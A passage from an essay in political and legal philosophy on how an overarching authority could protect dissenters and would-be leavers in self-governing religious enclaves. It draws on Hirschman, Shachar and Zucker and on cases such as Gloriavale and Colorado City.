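Judith, a 36-year-old midwife, lives in Hanna's enclave. She believes in its religion, sings at its weddings and has no wish to live anywhere else. She also says openly that girls should stay at school until they are sixteen, as the boys do. She wants the enclave to change that rule, and a ticket and a leaving payment don't help her with that.

### How leaving affects the people who stay

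In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman argued that exit and voice can strengthen or weaken each other. If Judith is the only midwife for miles and could easily find work elsewhere, the elders have a reason to listen to her. Once she has left, they can ignore her views. In an extract reprinted in a journal in 1994, Hirschman describes voice as "fatally weakened" when a group's most valuable members leave.

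Suppose the enclave has 100 adults, and 40 of them want longer schooling for girls. To get a majority, they need to win over 11 of the other 60. If 25 of the 40 leave, the remaining 15 are only 20% of the 75 adults left, and they need to win over 23 of the same 60. The reform has become much harder to win, even though nobody has changed their mind about schools.

Leaders can take advantage of this. *Exit strategies*, in strategy+business, quotes Hirschman's remark that Latin American rulers have long encouraged their critics to go into voluntary exile. A common fund for leavers would make it cheaper for leaders to do the same.

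Departures can also help the people who stay. Hirschman returned to the question in 1993, after the collapse of East Germany. For decades many of the country's critics had gone to the West, some because the government expelled them, and the opposition at home stayed weak. In 1989 tens of thousands of people left within a few months, many of them through Hungary, and crowds in Leipzig chanted "We're staying here" and demanded reform. Hirschman concluded that this time exit and voice had worked together. But those departures were sudden and public, and they hurt the state, whereas an enclave's leaders may be glad to lose two or three critics a year.

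A threat to leave also gives the most influence to people the community would miss. The elders would worry about losing their midwife, but not about losing a widow who lives on charity. The widow has leverage only if others act with her, so she needs to be able to meet with them.

The authority should not make leaving harder in order to keep critics in, because that would restrict Hanna's freedom to leave for the sake of Judith's campaign. It can protect former members' right to visit, write to people inside and apply to come back, so that the reformers do not lose their allies altogether.

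### Dividing authority by subject

The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar (2000), in *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies*, describes a "paradox of multicultural vulnerability". When a state lets a minority group govern matters such as marriage by its own traditions, the group's rules place a heavy burden on some members, usually women, who may lose rights they hold as citizens. A policy meant to reduce inequality between groups therefore increases it within one of them. An archipelago design gives communities far more power than the states Shachar discusses do, so it makes the problem worse.

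She proposes joint governance in place of the two usual answers, which are to impose the same law on everyone or to accept the harm out of respect for other cultures. Like Okin, she objects to making a woman choose between her community and fair treatment. Joint governance rests on what she calls the "no monopoly" rule, under which neither the state nor the group may govern alone in an area that matters greatly to both, such as education or family law.

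The rule is workable because such areas can be divided into smaller subjects. Marriage law, for example, determines people's status, meaning who is married and who belongs to the group. It also determines what spouses owe each other and who gets the property and the children if they separate. Shachar would typically let the group decide status and the state decide the rest.

Her main example is the *agunah*, or anchored woman. In Orthodox Jewish law a wife needs her husband's consent to a religious divorce, and no rabbi can give it in his place. If he refuses, she cannot remarry within the faith, even after a civil court has divorced her. Some husbands demand property or custody in return for their consent. Shachar imagines a couple with no children and savings of $10,000. If state law gives each of them $5,000 after a year apart, whatever the religious court thinks of the marriage, the husband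 cannot get more by refusing. If the religious court controlled the money too, he could demand $8,000 for his consent, and a devout wife might pay.

Some husbands refuse out of spite, and no property rule will change their minds. For such cases, Shachar would let the wife take the question of status to the state as well if the group has found no remedy within a fixed time. This is a partial exit, in which a person opts out of one of the community's rules or courts but remains a member.

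Shachar hopes that few women will need it. She expects leaders who stand to lose authority over marriage to look first for a solution in their own tradition. In *Transformative accommodation* (2001), a chapter of her book, she writes that the group and the state must each "bid" for members' loyalty. Some evidence for this comes from New York, where very conservative Orthodox representatives asked the state for help in 1983. By Shachar's account, they did so after growing numbers of women had left because they could not get a religious divorce. The resulting law required anyone who applied for a civil divorce to swear that he or she had removed any barriers to the other spouse's remarriage. The departures therefore helped women who stayed, though the religious rule itself did not change.

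Mitnick (2003), reviewing the book in *Individual Vulnerability and Cultural Transformation*, calls the approach path-breaking but thinks it would do little for most members at risk. To use a partial exit, a woman has to know that it exists, get to an outside court, and then go home to neighbours who know where she has been. Shachar sees this danger and wants the remedy fixed in advance so that women don't have to fight for it case by case. Even so, a civil ruling cannot make the community regard an *agunah* as free to marry, which may be what matters to a devout woman.

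Competition may also change the outside court. *Transforming Transformative Accommodation*, a study of Palestinian-Muslim wives who claimed maintenance in Israel's sharia and civil courts, argues that the two kinds of court influence each other. If so, the authority would have to check periodically that its own courts still offered women a real alternative.

### Between intervention and the door

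In *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022), Miriam Zucker argues that the literature offers minority women a false choice. Either the state uses its power against their families, which can mean prison for a husband or father, or it lets the women leave and does nothing more. Neither option addresses the state's own part in the problem. In South Africa, for instance, colonial courts and officials wrote down a version of customary law that treated women as permanent minors, unable to make contracts or hold property.

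Zucker thinks a state that helped cause the harm should start by repairing the part it caused. It can open its family courts, legal aid and welfare payments to women who could not use them before, and let each woman decide whether to use them. Zucker combines this with what she calls gradational exit. Leaving can range from dropping one custom to moving away for good, and small departures encourage others until the custom itself changes.

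South Africa's 1998 law on customary marriage shows how this can work. Most participants in the consultations opposed abolishing polygamy, partly because they expected a ban to leave existing wives without protection. The law kept polygamy but confirmed that wives can own property, gave them equal custody rights and moved divorce to the family courts. A man who wants another wife must ask a court to approve a contract about the family's property. Zucker warns against copying this everywhere, because a contract does not help a wife who cannot afford to go to court. She adds that many Bedouin husbands in Israel abandon a first wife without divorcing her, so a contract there would have to protect her from the day of the second wedding.

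Zucker's argument about responsibility also applies to an overarching authority. An authority that recognises an enclave's courts and lets its police enforce their judgments helps produce the results. But partial exit works only for rules that a person can stop following on her own. Judith could hire an outside teacher for her daughter, but the enclave would still send every other girl home at eleven.

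### Three members who did not want to go

Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, and lived on its reservation. In 1939 the Pueblo adopted a rule that denied membership to the children of women who married outsiders, but not to the children of men who did. Martinez married a Navajo man two years later. Her children grew up in the community, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington note in their edition of the case, but had no rights in it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*, they could not vote, hold secular office, inherit their mother's house or stay on the reservation after her death.

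Martinez sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act, which forbids tribes to deny people the equal protection of their laws. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise such suits against a tribe or its officers in federal court. The Court did not find that the rule was fair, but its decision left Martinez with a legal right that she could press only within the Pueblo.

The judges had a good reason for restraint, because a tribe that cannot decide who belongs to it has lost much of its self-government. An enclave that volunteers founded ten years ago has a weaker claim to control its membership. Shachar's method also suggests a compromise in which the Pueblo would decide who counts as a member for ceremonies and office, while outside law would protect the children's home.

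Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman from the Tobique reserve in New Brunswick, lost her legal status as an Indian in 1970 because she married a man who was not Indian, though an Indian man who married an outsider kept his status. When her marriage broke up, she wanted to live on the reserve again, but the law gave her no right to. She complained to the UN Human Rights Committee under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In *Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), the committee found that Canada had violated her right to enjoy her own culture with other members of her group, because she could do that only at Tobique and keeping her out was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the tribe's identity. The committee did not judge the marriage rule itself, since she had lost her status before the covenant bound Canada.

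The decision supports a right to return, which would help anyone who leaves an enclave for a marriage or a job and later regrets it. Zucker points out that the marriage rule came from a Canadian statute of 1869, not from ancient custom. Parliament repealed it in 1985, and many women and their children regained their status. But a right to return can be slow to take effect. Many bands, short of money and mostly led by men, refused to take these women and children back, and until 2019 the law still treated some women's descendants less favourably than men's.

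*Molla Sali v. Greece* (2018) comes closest to partial exit. Chatitze Molla Sali's husband belonged to the Muslim minority in Thrace, in north-eastern Greece. He had a notary draw up an ordinary Greek will that left her everything. His sisters contested it, and Greece's highest civil court held that Islamic law governed the estates of Muslims there, so she lost three-quarters of the property. The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Greece had discriminated against her, because a non-Muslim's widow would have inherited everything under the same will. It added that a state may not refuse members of a minority the choice of ordinary law.

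A member of an enclave could use that principle to choose an outside court and keep her religion. But in this case the husband made the choice. If he had preferred Islamic law, his widow would have received her quarter, and the principle would not have helped her. An authority that offers a choice of law should therefore check who is making the choice, and give a spouse a minimum share that nobody else can sign away.

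### Shunning

Suppose the elders tell everyone to stop speaking to Judith until she drops the subject of schools. Each of her neighbours is free to avoid her, and Barry counted lost friendships among the losses that a liberal state should tolerate. A congregation may also believe God commands it to keep apart from sinners, and a state that made members of the congregation eat with sinners would be forcing them to act against their consciences.

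The Supreme Court of Canada protected this freedom in another case from 2018. A congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses in Calgary had expelled an estate agent, Randy Wall, for drunkenness. He said he had lost most of his business because many of his clients were Witnesses. The court held unanimously that judges may review such a decision only if a legal right is at stake, such as a contract or property right, and Wall had none. In the Lakeside case, by contrast, the Hutterites stood to lose their homes and living, so the court examined how the colony had treated them.

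Judith's position is closer to that of the Hutterites. If a whole town shuns her, she may have nobody to buy bread from. A law could try to solve this by banning shunning as a punishment but permitting it as a free choice of company. If the elders offer to end the shunning as soon as she stops speaking out, it looks like a penalty for speech. But the Amish also lift the shunning of a member who repents, and they regard the practice as a way to bring him back. A ban based on motive would require officials to decide which description of a religious practice was true.

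It is easier to look at what people withhold. Judith's neighbours may refuse to befriend her, eat with her or let her sing in the choir. The shop, the clinic, the school and her employer must not turn her away, and the elders must not punish a sister who keeps visiting her. Under these rules she can live in the town, though perhaps very unhappily. No authority can make people like her, and some dissenters will give in because they cannot bear being shunned.

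### Expulsion

A member expelled from a religious enclave can lose her home as well as her place in the church, but the enclave can decide the two separately. It should be free to remove Judith from its church for her opinions, because a church that cannot choose its members has little freedom of association. The enclave should need a stronger reason to remove her from her home, such as violence, theft or a lasting refusal to do her share of the work.

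This is too strict for very small groups. Twelve people who share a kitchen cannot reasonably be expected to go on living with somebody they have come to detest, so they should be able to ask her to leave if they give her notice and money. A larger enclave may argue that it exists for believers and that a town full of former believers would defeat its purpose. That argument has some force against Tomas, who read and signed the charter, but much less against people who were born there. Judith also still believes, and if the elders call her a heretic for wanting longer schooling, an outside judge is badly placed to decide whether they are right. It is safer to protect the homes of people born in an enclave, whatever they believe.

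Before a member loses her home, she should have a written charge, time to answer it, and a hearing before at least one person who has no part in the dispute. She should also stay in the house until the case is over, because an expelled member who wins her appeal a year later may find another family living there. A fair hearing won't protect a member who criticises the elders if the charter makes that an offence, because an honest judge will have to find her guilty.

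### Which guarantees suit an enclave that is not a democracy?

| Guarantee | What Judith could do | Could a single ruler still govern? |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Tell the elders and her neighbours that the rule is wrong | Yes, since he may refuse every request |
| Assembly | Meet other reformers | Yes, and he may limit the time and place |
| Published rules | Find out what she may be punished for | Yes |
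| Fair hearing | Answer a charge before she loses her home | Yes, but he cannot expel people at once |
| Partial exit | Take a property dispute to an outside court | Yes, except over the subjects she can take elsewhere |
| Vote | Help to change the rule or the elders | Only if the members agree to keep him |

Monasteries have long combined several of these with obedience. The sixth-century Rule of Saint Benedict requires the abbot to call all the monks together on important matters and hear each of them, including the youngest. The abbot then decides alone, and the monks must obey. A silent order could not allow speeches at dinner, but it could let a monk write to the abbot, or talk to the others at a set hour, without punishment. Speech and assembly are the guarantees that rulers most often call a threat to order, so an outside body would have to judge whether a limit on time and place had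 become a ban.

Whether dissenters need a vote is a harder question. In *Exit and Voice*, an anarchist's criticism of Moldbug's Patchwork and similar plans, Carson (2025) argues that a world with exit but no voice cannot be free. Even if people arrange much of their lives for themselves, some things, such as a workplace, a power supply or a shared house, need a single policy for everybody. If the members have no say in that policy, the owner decides, and everyone else can only submit or leave. For Carson, freedom includes a say in the decisions that affect people where they live now.

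His point about single policies is right, and it explains why partial exit cannot replace voice. Judith can take her savings to another court, but the enclave has only one school. Still, not every community must hold elections. A monk who promises to obey an abbot has decided how much say he wants, and if the authority forced a vote on him, it would abolish a way of life he chose. (Benedictine monks do elect their abbots.) Carson's argument is much stronger for people born under a ruler, who never made that promise.

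The authority could therefore exempt an enclave with no children from holding votes. An enclave that raises children would have to hold a secret ballot every twenty years or so on whether to keep its form of government. A ruler who won it could go on ruling alone. Judith might well lose, since 60 of the 100 adults disagree with her about schools and perhaps even more like the elders. But where people keep their doubts to themselves, as the nine former Hutterites did, she would learn from the count roughly how many want a change.

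## What is owed to members who are kept from leaving?

Judith, the midwife, wants to stay and change the enclave's rules. Jonas, who is 29 and milks its cows, has wanted to leave for two years. Nobody has ever locked him in or hit him, but the nearest bus stop is 40 kilometres away, and the elders control the cars and keep his identity card in a safe. He has worked since he was eight and has no savings, and the elders say he owes the community 9,000 for an operation. He depends on the community's clinic for the insulin that keeps him alive. Last winter an elder reminded him that his parents live in a house the community owns.

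He might get round any one of these obstacles, but together they hold him about as well as a fence would.

| What holds Jonas | What the overarching authority should guarantee | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guards or distance | Transport from his door within a day of his asking, and a court order against anyone who stops him | He has to get a message out first |
| Withheld papers | Documents that the authority itself issues and replaces the same day | Some destinations may refuse replacements |
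| Debt | A right to leave first and settle the debt afterwards, in an outside court | He may believe the elders' figure and never ask |
| Unpaid work | A leaving payment at once, and back wages later | The claim for wages may take years |
| Threats to relatives | An offer to take the relatives too, and protection for any who stay | A quiet threat is hard to prove |
| Dependence for care or medicine | Treatment outside from the first day, and a copy of his medical records | He may not dare to ask for the records |

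Jonas can carry a month's insulin in a bag. His aunt, who has had a stroke and needs help to wash and eat, can't use a ticket at all, and her carers decide whether she gets to a telephone. She would need a nurse for the journey and a bed at the other end. The authority would have to arrange both before anyone at home knew she had asked. (How officials would find people like her in the first place is a separate problem.)

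### Habeas corpus, Article 12 and forced labour

Habeas corpus is a judge's order that whoever is holding a person bring them to court and justify the detention. A friend can usually apply on the captive's behalf, and the order works against private people as well as governments. In 1891 an Englishman named Jackson seized his wife outside a church and kept her in his house, believing that marriage gave him the right. The Court of Appeal freed her. The order would help Jonas if the elders locked him in the barn, but it would do little about his insulin or his parents' house, because a judge would probably find that nobody was detaining him.

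Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, including their own. It also protects freedom of movement within a country, which matters for an enclave inside one. In its General Comment 27 (1999), the UN Human Rights Committee reads the article as including a right to travel documents, and expects states to stop private people, including relatives, from interfering. Its examples of abuse include refusing to let family members travel together and expelling an applicant's children from school. But the covenant binds only states that have joined it. In Moldbug's Patchwork, Jonas would have nowhere to take a complaint, because there is no authority above the rulers.

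The International Labour Organization's convention of 1930 defines forced labour as involuntary work demanded under threat of a penalty. The organisation counts the loss of rights or privileges as a penalty, as well as violence. In *Siliadin v. France* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found forced labour and servitude where a Togolese teenager had worked about fifteen hours a day for a couple in Paris, without pay and without her passport. The court reached this finding even though she sometimes went out to take the children to school, so people can be in forced labour or servitude without being locked in.

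The convention exempts minor communal services if the members or their representatives have a say in whether the work is needed. Jonas's elders would claim this exemption. It might cover a day of clearing the village ditches, but it is unlikely to cover 60 hours a week in a dairy that sells milk to outsiders.

### Gloriavale

Gloriavale is a Christian community in a remote part of New Zealand's West Coast. Neville Cooper, who later called himself Hopeful Christian, founded it in 1969. According to the Employment Court's *Pilgrim v Attorney-General* (2023), it had about 600 members, most of them children. Members must obey the Overseeing Shepherd, who answers only to God and chooses his own successor. In 1995 a court sent Cooper to prison for sexual offences against young women in the community. He later returned as Overseeing Shepherd and held the post until he died in 2018.

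Members own nothing individually. The Employment Court's *Courage v Attorney-General* (2022) describes how adult men's shares of the profits went into bank accounts and were then automatically transferred to a communal account. Children worked from about the age of six. Hosea Courage, who grew up there, testified that a manager once refused him dinner because he was too slow at picking sticks out of moss in the factory. Girls joined domestic teams full time at about 15 and usually learned which team they were on from a roster on a notice board. In a typical week in 2018, the women cooked more than 11,000 meals and washed at least 17,000 items.

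Three men and six women who had left Gloriavale asked the court to declare that they had been employees. The community's leaders called the children's work chores and the adults' work voluntary. Chief Judge Christina Inglis ruled for the men in May 2022 and the women in July 2023, holding that some of the nine had been employees from the age of six. She stressed that the religion was not on trial. *Pilgrim v Attorney General 2022 NZEmpC 53*, a page by the support trust Gloriavale Leavers, quotes her main reason in the women's case. The women worked because their leaders told them to and had trained them from birth to accept it. Refusing could mean losing family and friends and having to live in a world they "had been taught to fear".

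Government labour inspectors had twice decided the opposite. In 2017 they only read documents, and gave weight to the members' written agreement to forgo their individual rights to income. Before their second report, in 2021, they visited the community and, according to Gloriavale Leavers, interviewed 39 members and 13 former members but no children. Most of the residents they spoke to said they were happy and had signed willingly. In August 2026 Inglis ruled that the inspectors' decisions were legally flawed. According to the Employment Court's *2026 Decisions of public interest* (2026), their errors included relying on the signed partnership agreements despite evidence of duress and failing to look into the children's position.

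The inspectors reasoned much like the Canadian majority in *Hofer v. Hofer*, which held the Hutterites to their agreement. Inglis instead asked how much choice people had when they signed. The residents who said they were happy may well have meant it, and rulings about nine people who left do not show that everyone else felt trapped. But factory work would be unacceptable for a six-year-old even if the child were content.

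Inglis decided whether these people were employees, which is a different question from whether their work was forced. The leavers are still seeking declarations of slavery and servitude. Inglis's findings fit the 1930 definition of forced labour fairly well, although the leaders can point out that some people left. Anna Courage left alone in 2018, and Pearl Valor left in 2021 with her husband and five children. The government lawyers who advised the inspectors thought the religious consequences of leaving mattered too: "It is hard to see a more potent threat than eternal damnation." Although an authority can't ban warnings of hell, a court can consider them when deciding whether someone who believed them worked voluntarily.

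### Appeals, wages and the position in late 2026

The women's victory is not yet final. The Court of Appeal rejected most of Gloriavale's grounds of appeal in December 2023, but in May 2024 it agreed to consider whether the women had worked for reward and, if not, whether they were volunteers. According to RNZ's *Gloriavale worker decision appealed by community leader* (2025), the community's lawyer argued at the hearing that members had worked to support a communal ideal. The appeal was still pending in June 2026, according to the trade magazine article *Gloriavale wage arrears claims survive as Labour Inspector loses on timing* (Human Resources Director, 2026). The Employment Court's *Appellate judgments 2026* (2026) listed no decision as of late November.

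The community's argument would apply much better to Tomas, who chose his island as an adult, than to people whose community raised them never to expect wages. Judges could rule against Gloriavale on this ground without treating every monk as an employee.

In May 2026 Inglis also decided how far back the nine could claim. New Zealand normally gives workers six years to sue for unpaid wages, and Gloriavale's leaders wanted to count from the day of the work. She ruled that the six years began only after each person had left, because nobody inside could have discovered the claim or taken it to an outside authority. An archipelago should adopt this rule, or leaders could defeat a claim by keeping a worker long enough. The labour inspectors lost their own case against the leaders because they sued too late. They had known the main facts since 2017 but waited until September 2024. Members should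 therefore be able to sue for themselves, without depending on an official to act in time.

In August 2026, another 61 leavers claimed nearly NZ$40 million in lost wages and compensation, or about NZ$650,000 each, according to Human Resources Director's *Gloriavale leavers seek $40 million in landmark slavery claims* (2026). The first nine had asked for NZ$5.2 million. Nobody has yet ruled on these amounts. The claims are against the Overseeing Shepherd, whom Inglis identified as the women's employer, but their total is close to the NZ$47 million in net assets recorded for the community's trust. If the trust had to pay, part of the cost would fall on children still living in the community. A community can avoid this kind of liability by paying people for their work as they do it.

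The trust also lost its charitable status on 23 September 2026 for serious wrongdoing. The Otago Daily Times' *Gloriavale's Christian Church Community Trust loses charity status* reports that the charities board nevertheless accepted that the current trustees had worked hard to change things. In November the High Court upheld the government's decision to cancel the registration of the community's school, which officials considered unsafe. News Wire's *Gloriavale Christian School on New Zealand’s West Coast to close* (2026) gives 18 December as the deadline for its roughly 80 pupils to move. The Otago Daily Times' *Gloriavale school’s registration cancelled amid ministry push for closure* reports that officials had also worried that most teenagers could not continue past Year 11.

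Gloriavale may continue to operate. In May 2026, four years after the men won their case, the court was still arranging to hear the wage claims. This delay is another reason to pay members who leave from a common fund first.

### When relatives pay for a departure

Alexander's embassy would give Jonas a ticket tonight, but he may well decide to stay if his parents would lose their house because he left. Governments have long used relatives to keep people from leaving. East Germany often let people visit the West only if a husband or wife stayed behind, and Eritrea has fined and jailed the parents of young people who fled conscription.

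The most direct remedy is to offer to take the family along. Officials would have to ask each adult alone, because otherwise a husband might answer for his wife. If Jonas tells his parents beforehand, one of them might tell an elder, so he should be able to leave first and have officials make his parents the same offer within hours, before the elders can respond. The offer should stay open for years. Anna Courage's mother, Virginia, left Gloriavale fifteen months after her daughter, with her husband and nine of her children.

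If his parents prefer to stay, the authority should forbid the enclave to take away their house, work or food because their son has gone. Leaders will rarely admit to that motive, so the law could presume it. For two years after Jonas left, the elders could evict either parent only after convincing an outside judge that they had another good reason. This might delay the eviction of somebody who deserved it, but that is a minor harm if the rule makes the threat less believable to the next person who wants to leave. Jonas could also record the elder's remark with an official before he went.

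Contact after a member leaves protects both the member and the family who stay. If Jonas can telephone every Sunday, he will soon hear if his father has lost his job. His parents would need the same protection as Hanna's mother if they wanted to stay in touch, and the enclave should not be allowed to open their letters. If they refuse to speak to him, an official could ask them privately once a year whether that is their own choice.

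### Good reasons to stop someone leaving

Article 12 permits limits on leaving if they have a basis in law and are necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. Elders who want to keep Jonas will therefore look for a respectable reason. Whatever reason they give, they should have to prove it to an outside judge within three days, and any order to keep him should have an end date. (Somebody must also be able to make the elders obey the judge.)

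Someone who has stabbed a neighbour should not avoid prison by leaving the community. But a community's leaders could make it a crime to "disturb the unity of the community", with a sentence of two years, and charge anyone who talks about leaving. Enclaves could adapt the rules of extradition, under which countries usually hand over a suspect only if the act is a crime in both places, and have traditionally refused to do so for political offences. An enclave could hold people only for offences on a common list, such as violence, theft and fraud, and its penalties for anything else would end when the member left. Leaders could still bring a false charge of theft to stop someone leaving, so a judge should look at the evidence before letting them hold the person for trial. Anyone convicted could ask to serve the sentence in another enclave.

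Quarantine is easier to check. After exposure to measles, for example, a doctor may reasonably ask someone who is not immune to stay away from others for 21 days. But elders could invent an outbreak whenever an official was due, or keep extending the quarantine for a real one. If they still drove to market, the judge would have good reason to doubt them. An outside doctor should confirm the disease, and Jonas should be free to spend the 21 days outside the enclave's control.

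Guardianship protects adults who cannot decide where to live, such as some people with advanced dementia. The Soviet Union abused the idea by diagnosing dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and confining them in hospitals. Until 2019, Saudi Arabia required women to get a male guardian's permission to travel abroad. An enclave could likewise treat doubt as an illness or make every unmarried woman somebody's ward. The authority should recognise a guardian only if an independent doctor finds that the person cannot understand and weigh the decision about where to live. Someone who needs help with everything after a stroke may still be able to make that decision. A person's wish to leave should never count as evidence that they cannot.

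A community can demand that a member repay a debt, but it can rarely justify keeping him from leaving because of it. Article 11 of the same covenant forbids imprisoning people merely because they cannot fulfil a contract. Enclave leaders can abuse debt more easily than a bank can, because they can set both prices and wages. If they charge Jonas 300 a month for board and credit him with 280 for his work, his debt of 9,000 grows by 240 a year and he can never pay it off. A 1956 UN convention treats such arrangements as debt bondage when the value of the work does not fairly reduce the debt. The authority should let Jonas go and refer the debt to an outside court. The court could strike out any charge for his upbringing and subtract the wages he never received for 21 years of milking, which would probably leave the enclave owing him money. If he still owed anything, the court could let him pay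 it out of his earnings.

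## Who can enforce the guarantees against a community's own majority?

Suppose the charter of Jonas's enclave already promises that anyone may leave at any time. Jonas asks the constable to get his identity card out of the elders' safe. The elders appointed the constable, and he tells Jonas to go home. Jonas complains to the enclave's court, where two of the three judges are elders. The promise still stands, and most of his neighbours would say they believe in it, but it doesn't help Jonas because the people it restrains also run the police and the courts. An elected constable might be no better, since a majority that wants to keep Jonas would vote for someone who agrees.

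Much the same thing happened for decades in two small towns in the United States, although their residents had the same legal rights as other Americans.

### Colorado City and Hildale

Colorado City, Arizona, and Hildale, Utah, lie side by side on the state border. BuzzFeed News' *Polygamous Towns Found Guilty Of Violating Nonbelievers' Rights* puts their combined population at about 7,500. Fundamentalist Mormons settled the area, known as Short Creek, in the late 1920s. Most residents belonged to the polygamous sect that later had the Yearning for Zion ranch in Texas. Each town had a mayor and council, and the two shared a police force, the Colorado City Marshal's Office.

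A religious trust held most of the land, so the sect's leaders decided who lived in which house. After Warren Jeffs became prophet in 2002, the leaders cast out men they thought unworthy and gave their wives and children to other men, according to *After years of transformation, twin towns once run by FLDS sect* (Billeaud, 2026). In 2005 a Utah court took the trust from the church and put an accountant, Bruce Wisan, in charge of it, telling him to treat all religions alike. Residents could now get a legal right to a house from him, but they still needed police who would respect it.

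Judge H. Russel Holland found in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Judgment and Decree Granting Injunctive Relief* (2017) that the church chose and controlled both the marshals and the town officials in Colorado City. By 2007 the church also had a security force of several hundred people, some of them marshals. Town-owned cameras fed a control room in the church's meeting house, where leaders could see who attended and who came and went. Patrick Pipkin had an agreement with the trust to live in his own home, but the marshals kept him out because church leaders had told him to leave. They arrested Guy Timpson for trespassing while he was posting an eviction notice on a property he had the right to occupy. The marshals also ignored underage marriages and helped Jeffs hide from the FBI for over a year, according to Smith's *United States v. Colorado City Court of Appeals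 Decision* (2019).

The federal government sued the towns in June 2012. In March 2016 a jury found that they had discriminated against non-members in housing and services. The jury also advised the judge, who had the final say on policing, that the marshals had favoured the church and arrested people without good cause. It rejected the claims that they had used excessive force or searched property unreasonably. The jury awarded six victims about $2.2 million, which a settlement reduced to $1.6 million.

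The government then asked Holland to disband the police. He refused, calling this a "last resort". County deputies would have cost about twice as much or given residents less protection, and none of the government's investigations of larger police forces had led to disbandment, even where people had died.

An earlier and gentler order had not been enough. Fox 13's *Judge won't dissolve FLDS towns' police force* (2014) describes a suit by a couple, Ron and Jinjer Cooke, who said the towns had denied them services because they were not members. The judge in that case also left the police in place and chose narrower measures. Colorado City dropped its discriminatory rule on water connections but began to charge a fee for new ones, by then $12,000, which Holland suspected was too high. A town can replace an open ban with a price that has much the same effect, so his own order went into detail:

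- The towns had to hire two more officers after a wide search, and keep town managers and councillors out of police hiring and internal investigations. They also had to buy body cameras, train officers every year, and pay for an outside consultant and a mentor for the police chief.
- Colorado City had to approve a map dividing the trust's land into plots, so that residents could own their homes. A new occupant could have the water account transferred without the previous customer's permission.
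- Both towns had to publish the names of their officials and the agendas of their meetings.
- A monitor would report to the court, at first every 90 days, and the order would last for ten years.

Colorado City appealed, arguing that the government had to prove the town had an official policy of violating rights. The appeals court disagreed in 2019. Under the law, a town is responsible when its officers regularly violate people's rights, whatever its official policy. An archipelago would need the same rule, because otherwise an enclave whose charter protects rights could avoid responsibility when its officers regularly violate them.

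### What changed, and why supervision ended

The government said the towns had met the housing requirements by November 2018 and the policing requirements by May 2020. On 1 July 2025 the government and the towns jointly asked the court to end supervision because the towns had obeyed the order for years. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Order* (2025) granted the request the next day, ending supervision about 21 months early.

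The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Terminate Injunction* (2025) mentions only minor and temporary lapses. But the chronology in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Town of Colorado City* shows that the monitor found the towns out of compliance on the water fee in October 2022 and still out of compliance a year later. The towns were also slow to publish their minutes, and in May 2025 they had not done the required housing training. These failures are much less serious than false arrests. Still, both sides wanted the case to end, and the residents whom the order protected were not parties to it. A court should hear from such residents before it ends supervision.

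Life in the towns has changed. Isaac Wyler, whom the sect expelled in 2004, told Billeaud that the police used to ignore vandalism on his farm and that a local store would not sell him animal feed. He says his religion no longer affects how the police treat him. Hildale's mayor, Donia Jessop, is a former resident who returned. But the court was not the only cause of these changes. Jeffs is in prison for life, the trust has been selling its land, and many members have left the sect or moved away. Practising members now seem to be a small part of the population, so the case is only weak evidence of what a monitor could achieve in an enclave where the majority stays.

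Abuse has not disappeared either. In late 2024 a judge sentenced a sect member in Colorado City to 50 years in prison for crimes that included coercing girls into sexual acts. He had more than 20 spiritual "wives", ten of them underage.

The remaining believers may now need protection. When a Utah judge, Richard McKelvie, ended court oversight of the trust in 2019, lawyers for past and current members of the sect objected that the trust's new board favoured some people over others. Utah Public Radio (2019) quotes his reply: "I don't want to be the de facto mayor of Short Creek." His reluctance is understandable, but somebody has to hear complaints that the people now in power are treating those who used to hold it unfairly.

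An archipelago could not copy the case exactly. The American constitution forbids a town to set up an official religion, so the court could remove the church from government. Most archipelago designs would allow a theocracy, and its priests could lawfully appoint the police. To enforce the guarantees, an overarching authority would therefore need some officers of its own in every enclave whom the local leaders could neither choose nor dismiss.

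It would also need something faster than a lawsuit. Nearly eight years passed between the government's complaint and the date by which it says the towns had met every requirement, and after a wait that long Ruth, who is ten, would be almost 18.

### Five possible enforcers

Courts with monitors are one of several ways to restrain a local majority:

| Enforcer | Power | Knowledge | Risk of capture | Risk of overreach |
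|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong central authority | Can free a captive the same day | Poor without local staff | Hard for one enclave to capture, but disastrous if a faction does | High |
| Courts with monitors | Strong but slow, and only if somebody enforces their orders | Good on whatever the monitor examines | Monitors may grow close to the officials they meet | Moderate, since judges need evidence and others can appeal |
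| Treaty body without force | Publicity and persuasion | Depends on who manages to complain | Moderate, since governments usually choose its members | Low |
| Other enclaves refusing trade or recognition | Strong against an enclave that needs them | Patchy, and mostly from people who left | High, since they have interests of their own | Moderate, and an embargo hurts everyone inside |
| Nobody above the communities | None | Only what leavers report | There is nobody to capture | None from above, but local leaders can do as they like |

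Short Creek illustrates both failings of a strong central authority. Officials raided the sect in 1953, and the public backlash was so damaging that authorities ignored polygamy there until Jeffs took over, about half a century later. The raid did harm, and officials' fear of repeating it then left children without protection. Authorities will probably hesitate to intervene if their only option is a huge operation.

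A treaty body cannot protect a community's members immediately, but it can help them when a more powerful government is willing to act on its findings. In 1994 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Tasmania's ban on sex between men violated the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Australia's federal parliament, which could override state law, passed a law against such bans that year, and Tasmania repealed its ban in 1997.

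Other enclaves might refuse to trade with one that traps its members. A boycott could work against a port that depends on imports, but it might strengthen the leaders of a place like Short Creek. From 2010 the sect there had an inner group whose members gave everything they owned to the church and were supposed to get food only from its storehouse. An embargo would have made them even more dependent on whoever handed out the food. Trading partners also have mixed motives, since an enclave that buys cheap milk from Jonas's dairy gains from his unpaid work.

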